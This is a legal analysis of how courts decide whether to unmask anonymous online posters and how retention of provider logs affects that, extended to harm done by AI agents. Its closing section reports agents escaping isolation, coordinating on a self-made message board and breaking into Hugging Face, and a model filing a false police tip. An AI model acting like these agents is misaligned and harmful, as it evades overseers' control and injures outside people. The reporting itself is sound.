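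In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed and ordered the judge to dismiss the claim. The court said that the misspelling was as likely to be a typing error, and that no reasonable reader of a blog set up for opinions would take the other remarks as fact. It held that a defamation plaintiff must have enough evidence to defeat a motion for summary judgment. On that motion, a judge looks at the evidence, not just the accusations, to decide whether there is a real factual dispute for a trial to settle. The court rejected the motion-to-dismiss test because Delaware's own case law showed that even "silly or trivial" libel claims could pass it. Letting such claims through does no constitutional harm when the plaintiff already knows whom to sue, but when the defendant is anonymous, the plaintiff can get the name and then drop the suit.

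The Delaware court made an exception for evidence outside the plaintiff's control. A public figure such as Cahill has to prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Proof of what a speaker knew usually comes from questioning the speaker, which Cahill could not do without a name. The court therefore excused him from proving malice at this stage, but he still had to offer evidence that the statement was published, concerned him, was defamatory, would be understood as defamatory, and was false. A printout and a few sworn statements can supply most of that evidence.

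The Maryland Court of Appeals objected that a summary judgment test would make plaintiffs "essentially prove their case before even knowing who the commentator was". But it quoted the rule for a party seeking to win summary judgment, while Delaware requires the plaintiff only to survive a motion for it. Cahill, the Delaware opinion, uses "prima facie" and "summary judgment" for the same showing. Krinsky's prima facie test and Cahill's summary judgment test are therefore probably more similar in practice than their names suggest.

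### *Dendrite* and the balancing step

The best-known test is older than both and comes from a lawsuit by Dendrite International, which sold software and services to drug companies. Between March and June 2000, a poster called "xxplrr", John Doe No. 3 in the lawsuit, put nine comments about the company on Yahoo!'s message board. Some said that Dendrite had changed its accounting to raise its reported earnings, and one said that its president was trying to sell the company and that two buyers had turned him down. Dendrite swore that these claims were false and asked for the poster's name.

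The New Jersey Superior Court's *Dendrite International, Inc. v. John Doe No. 3* (2001) sets out these steps for trial judges:

1. The plaintiff must "undertake efforts to notify the anonymous posters", including by a message on the same board, and must then "withhold action" long enough for them to object.
2. The plaintiff must "identify and set forth the exact statements" that it claims are unlawful.
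3. The complaint must be able to survive a motion to dismiss, and the plaintiff must also "produce sufficient evidence supporting each element of its cause of action".
4. The judge must weigh the poster's "First Amendment right of anonymous free speech" against how strong the plaintiff's case is and how much it needs the name.

Doe No. 3 stayed anonymous because Dendrite could not show that the posts had harmed it. The company blamed them for a fall in its share price, but only its lawyer, who was not an expert on shares, made that connection. Trading records showed that the price fell on three of the days right after a post and rose on five, for a net gain of 3⅝ points. A vice-president swore that the posts "may" make it harder to hire and keep staff, but gave no example. The New Jersey Superior Court accepted that the claim would have survived an ordinary motion to dismiss, so Dendrite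 lost because the court also required evidence.

Courts in several other states, including Arizona and Maryland, have adopted the balancing step. In the Arizona case, the chief executive of Mobilisa, a communications company, had sent an intimate email from his work account to a woman he was seeing. Six days later an anonymous sender forwarded its contents to Mobilisa's managers under the subject line "Is this a company you want to work for?" Mobilisa sued for unauthorised access to its systems. The Arizona Court of Appeals combined Delaware's summary judgment test with balancing, which it thought judges needed because cases vary so much. For example, if the anonymous speaker is one of several witnesses who know the same thing, the plaintiff has little need for the name. The appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge had not done the balancing.

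In the Maryland case, Zebulon Brodie, who owned a Dunkin' Donuts shop, sued three members of a local forum over remarks about a burned house and a dirty shop. The remarks about the house turned out to be aimed at the developer who had bought it from him, and two other members had written the remarks about the shop. By the time Brodie's lawyer worked this out, Maryland's one-year limit for defamation suits had passed. The Maryland Court of Appeals ruled that all five members could stay anonymous and recommended that courts follow *Dendrite*'s steps in future cases.

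Three of its seven judges disagreed with the balancing step. Judge Sally Adkins wrote for them that defamation law already balances speech against reputation through its privileges and special rules for public officials. She argued that a further balancing step would let a trial judge apply a "superlaw" of internet defamation and stop a claim that met every ordinary requirement. The Delaware court had dropped the step for a similar reason, saying that "the summary judgment test is itself the balance".

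The dispute over the balancing step may matter less than its prominence suggests, because none of the courts in the three leading cases used that step to refuse a name to a plaintiff with good evidence. Dendrite lost for lack of evidence, Brodie had sued the wrong people, and the Arizona court left the balancing to the trial judge.

### The harborwatch post under each test

In the version where harborwatch is Marsh's former employee, he wrote that she took deposits from three customers and never did the work. The table gives the likely results in two cases. In the first, Marsh files a complaint alleging that this is false but offers no evidence. In the second, she also files a sworn statement and the invoices, bank records and photographs for every job on which she took a deposit.

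| Test | Leading case | Result in that case | Marsh with a complaint only | Marsh with sworn evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good faith | *AOL* (2000) | AOL had to give the names | Gets the name | Gets the name |
| Survives a motion to dismiss | *Seescandy.com* (1999) | Company could request discovery | Probably gets the name | Gets the name |
| Prima facie evidence | *Krinsky* (2008) | Poster stayed anonymous | Probably refused | Gets the name |
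| Summary judgment | *Cahill* (2005) | Poster stayed anonymous | Refused | Gets the name |
| Evidence plus balancing | *Dendrite* (2001) | Poster stayed anonymous | Refused | Probably gets the name, but may need proof of harm |
| Evidence plus balancing | *Mobilisa* (2007) | Sent back for balancing | Refused | Probably gets the name |
| Evidence plus balancing | *Brodie* (2009) | Posters stayed anonymous | Probably refused | Probably gets the name |

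The main difference is between the second row and the third, where accusations are no longer enough, but even that distinction is unclear. ZL, the company in the 2017 California case, won its appeal although it had relied on its complaint and the attached posts. Judge Adkins complained that the Maryland majority had not said whether a plaintiff needs any sworn evidence.

Courts could also differ on whether Marsh must prove harm. If no customer has cancelled, a judge who reads *Dendrite* strictly might refuse to order disclosure. California generally presumes harm when the damaging meaning is plain from the words, as when someone accuses a roofer of keeping deposits. Delaware does not require proof of damage either.

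If the post instead said "Marsh is a crook and nobody should hire her", Marsh would risk losing under any test that requires the judge to examine the words closely, because the judge might read them as opinion. She could still win under the good faith test. Under that test, the trial judge in Cahill's case ordered disclosure over the word "paranoid".

Balancing would matter most if harborwatch had also spent two years posting accurate reports about unsafe building sites. Unmasking him over the roofing post would then expose him to everyone he had ever criticised. Stanford Law School's *NY Appellate Court Protects Anonymous Speech Following Juelsgaard Clinic Brief* raises this danger about long-running accounts. A judge who was unsure about Marsh's evidence might refuse disclosure for that reason. But if her records were complete, his accuracy about other people would seem a poor reason to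 deny her request.

### Witnesses, sellers and file sharers

Sometimes a party wants the name of an anonymous person it does not plan to sue. In *Doe v. 2TheMart.com* (2001), a company sued by its shareholders sought the identities of 23 people who had posted about it. A federal court in Washington state required good faith, a link to a central claim or defence, direct relevance to that claim or defence, and proof that the information was unavailable elsewhere. It cancelled the subpoena. The test suits witnesses because there may be no claim against them for a court to assess. The Arizona Court of Appeals preferred one test for everybody and thought judges could consider a person's status as a witness when balancing the interests, although one judge dissented.

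The kind of speech can change the standard too. Quixtar, a direct-selling company, accused a competitor of running an online smear campaign and sought the names of five anonymous commenters. A trial judge applied the summary judgment test and, as MediaPost reported, found the case strong enough against three of them. The Ninth Circuit left that result in place. Its first opinion, in 2010, called the comments commercial speech, a category that includes advertising and gets less protection than political speech. In January 2011 the court replaced that opinion with *In re Anonymous Online Speakers*. According to MLRC's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Prior Ruling on Anonymous Online Commercial Speech* (2011), the new version did not decide the standard for commercial speech.

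The new opinion did say that the nature of the speech should be "a driving force" in choosing the standard. Later that year, in *SI03, Inc. v. Bodybuilding.com, LLC* (2011), the Ninth Circuit described the test for commercial speech as less protective, and set aside a ruling because the trial judge had applied the summary judgment test without first deciding what kind of speech was involved. *You Don't Know My Name* (Rich, 2011) argues that the court failed to clarify the law. The criticism is fair, because judges know the standard should vary but have little guidance on how much.

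People who share music files get still less protection. In *Sony Music v. Does 1–40* (2004), record companies sought the names of 40 Cablevision customers. A federal court in New York accepted that file sharing was speech to some degree, but with limited protection. It considered whether the companies had a prima facie claim, how specific their request was, whether they had another way to get the names, how much they needed them, and how much privacy the customers could expect. All five factors favoured disclosure. The federal appeals court in New York adopted the same factors in *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), and the record companies won again. Record companies can easily collect evidence for a prima facie claim, since they can list the songs, produce the copyright registrations and record the IP address that offered the files.

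### New York since 2024

New York's state courts had no settled test for ordering disclosure until recently. BehindMLM, the anonymous operator of a website about multi-level marketing, posted articles that accused several companies of fraud. One of them, GSB Gold Standard, sued Google in Germany. Google did not respond, so the German court ruled for GSB by default, without BehindMLM knowing about the case. GSB then asked a New York court to order Google and GoDaddy to identify her. The trial judge agreed, reasoning that the German court had already found the articles defamatory.

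In *Matter of GSB Gold Std. Corp. AG v Google LLC* (2024), the New York Appellate Division unanimously reversed that decision. Nobody had argued in Germany about whether the articles were true, so the German orders did not settle that question against BehindMLM. GSB had also made no attempt to notify her, although her website had a contact form. The court held that a plaintiff must now make reasonable efforts to give notice, and that a judge should consider the speaker's First Amendment rights, the prima facie case and the balance of the equities. GSB had quoted the exact statements, but its "broad and conclusory" denials did not establish that the statements were false.

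Stanford Law School, whose students had written a brief for six platforms including Reddit and Yelp, described this as an adoption of the *Dendrite* factors. But the court also cited *Sony Music*, and its list of factors is looser than New Jersey's. In October 2024 the same court refused to unmask an anonymous Google reviewer who had called a law firm's lawyers "rude". Bloomberg Law's *Google Evades NY Law Firm's Push to Identify User Behind Review* (2024) reports that the judges found only opinion in the review. New York's highest court declined to hear the firm's appeal in *Matter of Oved & Oved LLP v Google, LLC* (2025), so it has yet to approve or reject the test.

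### The complaint against each kind of test

ZL's case shows that a strict test can delay a plaintiff for years. Seven people who said they were current or former employees had criticised the company on Glassdoor. The trial judge compared the reviews to writing "on bathroom walls" and refused to order disclosure. More than a year later, he dismissed the case because ZL had still not delivered court papers to the reviewers, whom it could not identify. The California Court of Appeal reversed both decisions five years after ZL had sued, a delay few small businesses could have withstood.

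Judge Adkins was reluctant to put extra barriers in front of defamation victims because she suspected that defamation is more common on the internet than anywhere else and reaches more people. The Delaware court wrote that many plaintiffs sue merely to unmask their critics, relying on a law professor's account of such suits. Neither side has produced figures on how often the problem it fears occurs.

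A mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken disclosure. A plaintiff who loses for lack of evidence can sometimes come back with more, if the limitation period allows, but a speaker who has been identified cannot become anonymous again. BehindMLM had already received threats of violence, so a weak test might have put her in danger over a claim whose central point GSB had not supported. This favours requiring evidence, provided the plaintiff can realistically get it. Requiring a sworn statement and some business records places little burden on a plaintiff with a real complaint and helps to stop one who would have to lie under oath.

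The Delaware court also argued that victims of online defamation have a remedy outside court, since they can reply to the same readers on the same site. That argument was reasonable for two posts on a town blog, but it is much weaker when an agent can answer every reply within seconds from several accounts.

### What a victim can prove about an agent

If harborwatch is an agent, Marsh can still prove most of what the Delaware court required. She can print the post, show that it names her and swear that it is false. But she cannot show why it appeared, because the evidence of the agent's mix-up is in the operator's instructions and the model vendor's session logs.

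The missing evidence matters because defamation generally requires some fault by the defendant, such as carelessness, even when the victim is a private person. A false post by a former employee is itself some evidence of fault, because he worked for Marsh and probably knew whether she finished her jobs. A false post by an agent is much weaker evidence of its operator's fault, because the operator may never have heard of her. If judges required proof of the operator's fault before ordering disclosure, hardly any victim of an agent could meet the test.

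Delaware's exception for evidence outside the plaintiff's control would solve Marsh's problem, but it would also make the test worse at screening out weak claims. Proof of a false and damaging statement makes up most of the case against a human author, so a plaintiff who has it will often deserve to win. A plaintiff suing an operator would still have to prove the operator's fault, which is the hardest part, so courts would name more people who turn out to have done nothing legally wrong. A judge could reduce that harm by first ordering the operator to produce the instructions and relevant logs anonymously, through a lawyer. An operator who refused would have little ground to object if the judge ordered disclosure on the evidence Marsh had.

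Courts may also draw the line between fact and opinion differently for agents' posts. The Delaware court quoted rulings that treated message-board posts as opinion partly because they were full of spelling mistakes, vulgarity and exaggeration. An agent's post is more likely to be a tidy summary with dates and links, which a reader could easily take for research. That should make it easier for a victim to show that the post states facts.

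Matching statements to accounts will be harder. Brodie sued the wrong usernames partly because forum members kept quoting one another. An operator with forty agent accounts could accidentally cause the same confusion if several accounts repeated and reworded the same accusation. A judge who applied *Dendrite*'s second step rigidly would make Marsh prove exactly what each account said, even if one person ran them all. A fairer approach would be to accept one well-documented statement as grounds for identifying the operator, and address the other statements once she has the name.

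The *Seescandy.com* requirement to name a few likely sources of information would be a greater obstacle for Marsh, because she cannot tell which vendor's model wrote the post. A judge who followed that case should refuse to let her search every vendor's customer records on the chance that one of them identifies the operator.

### Intrusion, spam and scraping

Agents also do harm that involves no speech, as when one broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Identifying the operator in such a case does not expose an anonymous speaker, so the reasons for a demanding speech test mostly do not apply.

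However, the Arizona Court of Appeals refused to apply a lower standard in *Mobilisa*, the closest precedent. Mobilisa had argued for one because it was suing over access to its email system, not over anything the anonymous sender had said. The court said that unmasking the sender would chill speech just as much whatever Mobilisa called its claim, and that a lower standard would encourage plaintiffs to relabel their cases. An employer could, for example, allege unauthorised access just to identify a whistle-blower.

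But the sender in that case had sent a message criticising the company. The court's reasoning doesn't easily apply to an agent that copies a customer database and publishes nothing. A workable rule would depend on what the account did, regardless of how the plaintiff labels the claim. If the account, or another that appears to have the same operator, has published something about the plaintiff, the speech test should apply to the whole request. Otherwise, the plaintiff should only have to meet the ordinary standard for early discovery and provide evidence that the act happened and came from that account.

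Victims of intrusion can often supply that evidence from their own server records, and courts should require them to. Mobilisa's chief executive had sent copies of the email to his private address and his phone, so the fact that a stranger had it did not prove that anyone had broken into the company's system, and the anonymous sender denied doing so. The federal laws that Mobilisa relied on also require intentional access, and an agent's operator may dispute that he intended what the agent did. A victim cannot settle that question from server records and should not have to at this stage.

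The standard for spam would fall between those for intrusion and criticism. A million advertisements sent by an agent are commercial speech, so the Ninth Circuit's approach would support a lower standard for them than for a political post. Copies of the messages and proof that they came from the account should usually be enough to justify disclosure.

Scraping, the automated copying of web pages, is harder to classify. An agent that copies a photographer's whole catalogue for resale resembles the file sharers in *Sony Music*. An agent that collects a landlord's public listings to show that he discriminates is gathering material for speech, and the landlord has an obvious reason to call it trespass. The rule above would protect this second agent's operator only once the findings are online. Before then, a judge would need to ask what the copying was for.

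### Less proof for milder orders

Courts developed all these tests to decide only whether to order disclosure of a name. Someone harmed by an AI agent may need other things sooner, and courts could require less proof for those.

An order to preserve records could require the weakest showing, because nobody learns the operator's name and the company can delete the records if the complaint proves groundless. The AOL test seems about right for this order. The complainant would need to show a good faith basis for the claim and identify the account, the post and the dates. The order should cover a short period and a limited set of records, because stored records can leak and may contain other people's private information. Once the records are preserved, a higher standard for disclosure would be easier to defend.

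Suspending the account would require a stronger case. A victim might have to provide sworn evidence that the account had done the harm and was likely to continue. Suspension would also alert an operator who never reads the forum's messages, since he would probably notice that his agent could no longer post. A human could get the account restored by answering through a lawyer, without giving a name. Disclosure would require the most: prima facie evidence on everything within the victim's control, proper notice, and a real need for the name. Marsh might never ask for disclosure if the suspension led the operator to correct the post and pay her.

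The middle of this scale is legally weak because American courts are very reluctant to stop someone from speaking before a final ruling that the speech is unlawful. A judge might find it easier to order disclosure of harborwatch's name than to order the forum to suspend the account, even though only the suspension could be reversed. Whether that reluctance should protect an account run by software depends partly on whether anyone behind it has speech rights. The difficulty is smaller for intrusion and spam, and a platform needs no court order to suspend an account under its own terms of service.

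Making orders easy to get would also encourage low-effort requests. A company that wanted to silence its critics could have its own agent draft thousands of complaints, each good enough to freeze some records or suspend an account for a week. So even for the mildest orders, a named person should have to swear to the facts and pay the other side's costs if those facts were invented.

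## The records that identify an account holder, and how long they are kept

After a judge lets Helen Marsh try to identify harborwatch, she depends on what several companies recorded and whether they still have it. The companies delete their records on different schedules, and she can't ask for the internet provider's records until she has the forum's.

### What each record proves

GitHub is a website where programmers share code. Under its *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data*, a subpoena can yield the names, email addresses and billing information on an account, the IP address used to register it, and the IP address used at a specified time. GitHub releases the full login history only to criminal investigators with a court order or a warrant. A civil plaintiff therefore has to specify the times for which she wants an IP address, such as the minute when the post appeared.

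A login record shows that someone with access to the account connected from a particular IP address. The contact details show less. According to X's *Guidelines for law enforcement*, the company does not require users to give real names or verify an email address, and it cannot guarantee that account details are accurate. A working email address can still help even if the name is false, because the email company has its own login records. Marsh would need another subpoena to get them.

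The internet provider's log shows which customer's connection had the IP address at a given moment. According to Cox's *Law Enforcement Request FAQs*, if a subpoena leaves out the date and time, the company provides the details of every customer who had the address during the past six months or so, at $40 an account. Such a request could expose several households that had nothing to do with the post.

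Even the exact time may not be enough to identify the customer. IPv4 addresses, the older type of IP address, have run short, so providers have several customers share one address at once. To tell them apart, the provider needs the port number, which distinguishes connections that share an address. Cox has found port numbers "increasingly necessary" since July 2021, and Comcast's *Guidance for Law Enforcement* requires them for addresses on the company's Xfinity Wi-Fi network. The forum may never have recorded the port number. GitHub's list of what it can provide includes addresses, dates and times, but not ports.

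A user can also hide the address with a virtual private network, or VPN, which passes traffic through another company's computers. The forum then records the VPN company's address, and if that company keeps no logs, the user can't be traced any further through it. VPNs are ordinary products. The internet provider Sonic gives its customers one free, and the *Legal Guidelines* of Pressable, which hosts WordPress sites, suggest one to users worried about their anonymity.

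Payment records are often better evidence of identity, since a bank has usually checked who its customer is. But the company that received the payment may not have the card number. DigitalOcean, which rents out servers, offers only PayPal or Stripe transaction information under its *Law Enforcement Guidelines*, and this may include a country or postal code. Marsh would have to subpoena the payment processor for the cardholder's name, and a stolen or prepaid card might still lead her to the wrong person or to nobody.

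If the harmful post is on its own website, the company that registered the web address is another source. Gregory Gliner, the applicant in the § 1782 case, wanted to sue in Britain over an article on PoliticalLore.com that accused him of embezzlement and theft. The site's public registration record hid its owner. Dynadot, a California company, had supplied both the registration and the privacy service, and its terms require customers to give accurate names, postal addresses and phone numbers. According to the Ninth Circuit, Gliner's lawyer believed that Dynadot's files would identify, or lead to, both the site's operator and the article's author. The files seem more likely to reveal the operator, because registration records do not show who wrote a site's articles.

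### The subscriber and the person who acted

In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), the owner of the film *The Cobbler* traced repeated copying to an IP address in Portland, Oregon, and sent 400 notices there without getting a reply. According to Project DISCO's *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales Provides Additional Clarity on Contributory Infringement* (2018), the company then sued the unknown holder of the address and subpoenaed Comcast. Comcast's records named Thomas Gonzales, who ran an adult foster care home.

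The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Cobbler Nevada's claims against Gonzales. Several people and devices may use one connection, so identifying the subscriber "solves only part of the puzzle", as the court put it in a passage quoted in *IP Address Subscriber Isn’t Liable for Copyright Infringement by Users* on Eric Goldman's blog. The plaintiff must allege something more before a court can reasonably infer that the subscriber did the copying. The court also rejected a fallback theory that Gonzales was liable for failing to police his connection. According to Justia's *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018), that theory required an allegation that he had intentionally encouraged or induced the copying. Cobbler Nevada also had to pay $17,000 of his legal fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Adam Sandler Movie Entity Owes Legal Fees for Copyright Claim* (2018).

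*Cobbler Nevada* does not stop a plaintiff from getting a subscriber's name, and the D.C. Circuit allowed the Strike 3 subpoena two years later. The ruling applies at the next step, when the plaintiff wants to name the subscriber in the complaint. Marsh is better placed at that step than a film company, because she would probably recognise the name of a man who used to work for her, or of his wife. If harborwatch is an agent, she would not recognise the subscriber's name.

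### Who may disclose what

The Stored Communications Act, the federal law that prevents Marsh from obtaining harborwatch's private messages, separates the contents of communications, such as the text of an email or the files on a rented server, from records about customers, such as a name, a billing address or a login time. A company that carries or stores messages for the public may not disclose their contents unless an exception applies, such as the user's consent, and a civil subpoena is not an exception. The section on customer records, published by FindLaw, allows the company to give those records to a private person.

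The statute treats login times as records, so GitHub's refusal to release full login histories in civil cases is stricter than the law. A judge might order GitHub to produce more, but the plaintiff would have to spend time seeking that order.

Cable companies must also follow the Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984, which generally lets them give a private plaintiff a subscriber's personal information only if the subscriber consents, or if a court has ordered it and the subscriber has had notice. Comcast therefore rejects civil subpoenas signed only by a lawyer and requires an order signed by a judge that provides for notice and a chance to object. Sonic, which sells internet and telephone service in California, asks for less. It notifies the customer of a civil subpoena and waits two weeks before disclosing anything. So the procedure Marsh faces depends partly on which company provides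 her former employee's internet connection.

### How long companies keep the records

No general US law requires internet companies to keep logs that identify their users, according to a guide for online services by EFF (2004). EFF noted exceptions for data covered by other rules, such as financial transactions, and for data the government has asked a company to preserve. It advised services to keep personal information for no more than a few weeks. Current company policies are consistent with the guide. Sonic, for example, keeps records of telephone toll calls for 18 months because a Federal Communications Commission rule requires it, but keeps logs for changing IP addresses for at most 14 days, and sometimes not at all. Sonic's *Learn More About Our Privacy Policy* presents the short period as a benefit to customers.

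A 2006 European Union directive required telecoms companies to keep data about communications, though not their contents, for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, because it covered practically everyone, including people with no link to any crime. In 2016 the court ruled that member states' own laws could not require general retention of traffic and location data either. But in 2020 it accepted general retention of the IP addresses assigned to the source of a connection, for a strictly limited time, to fight serious crime. In 2024 it allowed France to use such records against online copyright infringement, provided that the companies store them in a way that prevents anyone from piecing together a user's private life. These rulings concern what governments may require for their own investigations and do not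 give private plaintiffs a right to the records.

Without a legal minimum, each company decides how long to keep its records. *Data retention, preservation and access*, a United Nations teaching module from UNODC, describes periods ranging from days to years. Among smaller American internet providers, Race Communications' *Legal Request* gives a maximum of 60 days. According to Kinetic's *Law Enforcement Support Center*, its address logs go back "many years", but the company purges them once a customer closes the account. A Kinetic subscriber who hears of a lawsuit early enough might be able to get rid of the record by cancelling the service. *Law Enforcement*, from Frontier Networks, gives a general period of 30 days. That company answers Canadian and American orders and is not the large US provider Frontier.

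Retention periods vary as much among platforms and hosts. Adobe's *Guidelines for law enforcement seeking customer data* give a retention period for sign-in addresses, but GitHub's and X's guidelines give no general retention period. German hosts publish more detail. Hetzner's *Data Privacy* covers customer accounts, and Hetzner (2020), a help page the company updated in July 2026, covers website logs. netcup's *Log Policy* covers remote logins to the servers it manages, and the *Privacy Policy* of Nitrado, which rents out game servers, covers logins.

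| Company | Type | Record | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comcast | Internet provider | Address log | 180 days |
| Cox | Internet provider | Address log | Up to 6 months |
| Race Communications | Internet provider | Log of changing addresses | 0–60 days |
| Frontier Networks | Internet provider | Address log | Generally 30 days |
| Sonic | Internet provider | Log of changing addresses | 0–14 days |
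| Kinetic | Internet provider | Log of changing addresses | Many years, until the account closes |
| Adobe | Platform | Sign-in addresses | 90 days |
| X | Platform | Information on a deactivated account | "Very brief period" |
| Pressable | Website host | General log data | Up to 30 days |
| Nitrado | Game-server host | Login addresses | Typically 120 days |
| netcup | Host | Remote logins to managed servers | 14 days |
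| Hetzner | Host | Website visitor logs, with addresses partly scrambled | 7 days by default |
| Hetzner | Host | Account data of an invoiced customer | 14 years after deactivation |
| DigitalOcean | Host | Contents of a rented server | Generally until the customer deletes it |

The short periods in the table mostly apply to connection logs, which a plaintiff needs to get from one company to the next. Companies keep names and billing records longer. Cox's *Notice to Parties* (2020) lists retention periods of three years for subscriber information and six months for address logs. For two and a half years, then, Cox could have had the customer's name on file but no way to link it to the address.

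### Preservation letters and orders

Under section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, police and other government agencies can send a company a letter requiring it to preserve existing records for 90 days while they get a subpoena or warrant, and they can renew the request for another 90 days. When DigitalOcean receives such a letter, it copies the account information to an offline file. Comcast accepts a renewal only if it arrives before the first period ends, and it refuses repeated requests that amount to ongoing surveillance.

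Marsh can send a letter too, but section 2703(f) gives it no force. Pressable accepts preservation requests only from law enforcement, and GitHub offers preservation only for official criminal investigations. She needs a judge's order, or a subpoena that reaches the company before it deletes the records. When DigitalOcean or Pressable receives a valid request for information, it preserves the necessary records before telling the user, so the user can't destroy them after getting the notice.

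Agencies with these powers also sometimes request records too late. Verizon's *Transparency Report* (2026) notes that the company regularly receives demands for data past its retention periods. TorrentFreak's *How Long Does Your ISP Store IP-Address Logs?* reported that courts had dismissed some private plaintiffs' file-sharing cases because the logs that would have identified the defendants were gone.

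### From the post to the name, in days

Suppose Marsh's former employee logs in from home and posts the accusation on day 0. The intervals below are assumptions, but none is unusually long for a court or a company. GitHub and DigitalOcean both ask for at least two weeks just to look into a request.

| Day | Event | Provider with 180-day logs | Provider with 90-day logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harborwatch posts | Log created | Log created |
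| 10 | A customer shows Marsh the post | 170 days left | 80 days left |
| 24 | Her lawyer sues and asks for early discovery | 156 | 66 |
| 45 | The judge allows a subpoena to the forum | 135 | 45 |
| 48 | The forum receives it and notifies harborwatch | 132 | 42 |
| 69 | The forum provides the login address and time | 111 | 21 |
| 73 | The lawyer asks for an order to the internet provider | 107 | 17 |
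| 94 | The judge signs it | 86 | Deleted on day 90 |
| 97 | The provider receives it | 83 | No record |
| 125 | After notice to the subscriber, the provider answers | Marsh gets the name | Marsh gets nothing |

With the provider that keeps logs for 90 days, Marsh misses the record by a week, even though nobody has opposed her. She could have avoided this by asking the judge on day 24 for a single order that also covered whichever provider the forum's answer pointed to. That provider would then have received the order on about day 72, 18 days before it deleted the log. That order would not have helped if the employee used Race Communications, which would have deleted the log by day 60, or Sonic, which would have deleted it before she sued.

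Even if the log is kept for 180 days, a dispute can prevent her from identifying the account holder. If harborwatch contests the forum's subpoena and loses after four months, the forum answers on about day 189, after the log is gone. A dispute at the second stage is much less risky, because by then the internet provider has received an order that identifies the record.

The record about to expire is at another company, and only the forum can tell which one, so ordering the forum to preserve its own records would not save it. A judge could order the forum to look up which provider owns the login address, which takes seconds with a free online tool, and to forward a preservation order to that provider. Marsh would not see the address, and the provider would not release a name. If the judge did this on day 45, the provider could have the order before day 50, in time to save any address log in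 the table that is kept for more than about seven weeks. The court could then take as long as it needed to decide on disclosure.

Marsh may also get a second chance to identify harborwatch if he logged in again, because each login starts a new retention period. An employee who returned to the forum on day 60 would have left a newer record at his provider. That record would show who was using the account on day 60, which is good evidence, but not proof, of who was using it on day 0.

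### When the address belongs to a server

If harborwatch is an agent on a rented server, the forum's login record leads to a hosting company, which removes some of Marsh's difficulties. A rented server often keeps the same address for as long as the customer rents it, and typically doesn't share it, so the exact minute and the port number matter less. DigitalOcean, for example, asks for a date range. The host may also keep its billing records longer than any log. If it received Marsh's order on day 97, it could probably still name the customer, whereas the internet provider with 90-day logs could not have named the former employee.

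The advantage depends on the customer's details being true. DigitalOcean does not verify them, and customers don't have to give a name or postal address. Hetzner sometimes checks an identity document when a sign-up looks suspicious, but it deletes the data right after the check, or within two months if an outside company did it.

If the name is false, Marsh can turn to the IP address from which the operator created the server. But an agent may run for longer than an internet provider keeps its logs. Suppose the operator set this one up from home eight months before it accused her. Even if his provider keeps logs for 180 days, it would have deleted the record of that connection about two months before the accusation. She would need a more recent connection record, such as a login to the host's control panel, but DigitalOcean lists connection logs among the data it cannot provide. The payment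 record would then be her best lead.

Each extra company also adds a deadline. In the timeline above, the internet provider receives its subpoena 49 days after the forum does. At that pace, if the host's customer is a reseller, the reseller receives its order on day 146. If the reseller has only a false name and the home IP address from which the operator logged in on day 0, his internet provider receives an order on day 195. That is 15 days too late for Marsh, who had 83 days to spare with this provider when harborwatch was a person. She also pays more. Sonic, for example, charges at least $150 for each customer or address in a civil subpoena.

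A foreign host can stop the search. Hetzner accepts only German court orders for its German data centres, and it keeps customers' names and payment data in the EU even when the server is in Virginia. An American order against its US subsidiary would not produce the payment details, because the subsidiary does not have them. Marsh would have to ask for help through the German legal system, and any log kept for only 180 days would probably be deleted before that process finished.

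The server may also contain the best evidence of why the agent accused her, including its instructions and its record of what it read. The operator can delete all of this quickly, and so can the agent if he gave it control of the hosting account. Marsh cannot get these files from the host with a civil subpoena, but she could demand them from the operator once she has sued him by name, if a copy survives. Her first order to the host should therefore require it to preserve the server's contents as well as the customer's details. DigitalOcean preserves only what a preservation request names, so a request about the customer's identity would not protect the files.

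## Matching an agent's actions to a customer of a model vendor

The records of the forum, the host and an internet provider lead, at best, to whoever rented harborwatch's server. The operator's model vendor also has a customer file, but Helen Marsh doesn't know which vendor to ask, and the vendor wouldn't know which customer she meant. If a complaint said only that some agent defamed a roofer on Tuesday evening, the vendor would have no practical way to pick one session out of all those running at the time.

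Chocron and colleagues propose to close this observability gap by placing recognisable content where the agent will read it, then asking vendors to search their logs for it.

### Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police

Two incidents in July 2026 show how victims and vendors now find each other. The first is the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an outside group that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what the agents did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking problems and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, some of them set up a message board in an internal software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day.

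Hugging Face announced the breach a few days before OpenAI's models were found to be the cause, as Moon reported on 22 July in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, describes how the two companies made the connection almost by accident. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked because they had already turned up in the attack. Both companies had a record of the same credentials, which was enough to connect their investigations. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials belonging to other third parties, whom the company also had to identify.

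In the second incident, the vendor identified the victim. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

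The police received the tip as an ordinary message from a stranger, and the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police searched the website's records and found the tip only after Anthropic told them. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had had minimal real-world impact.

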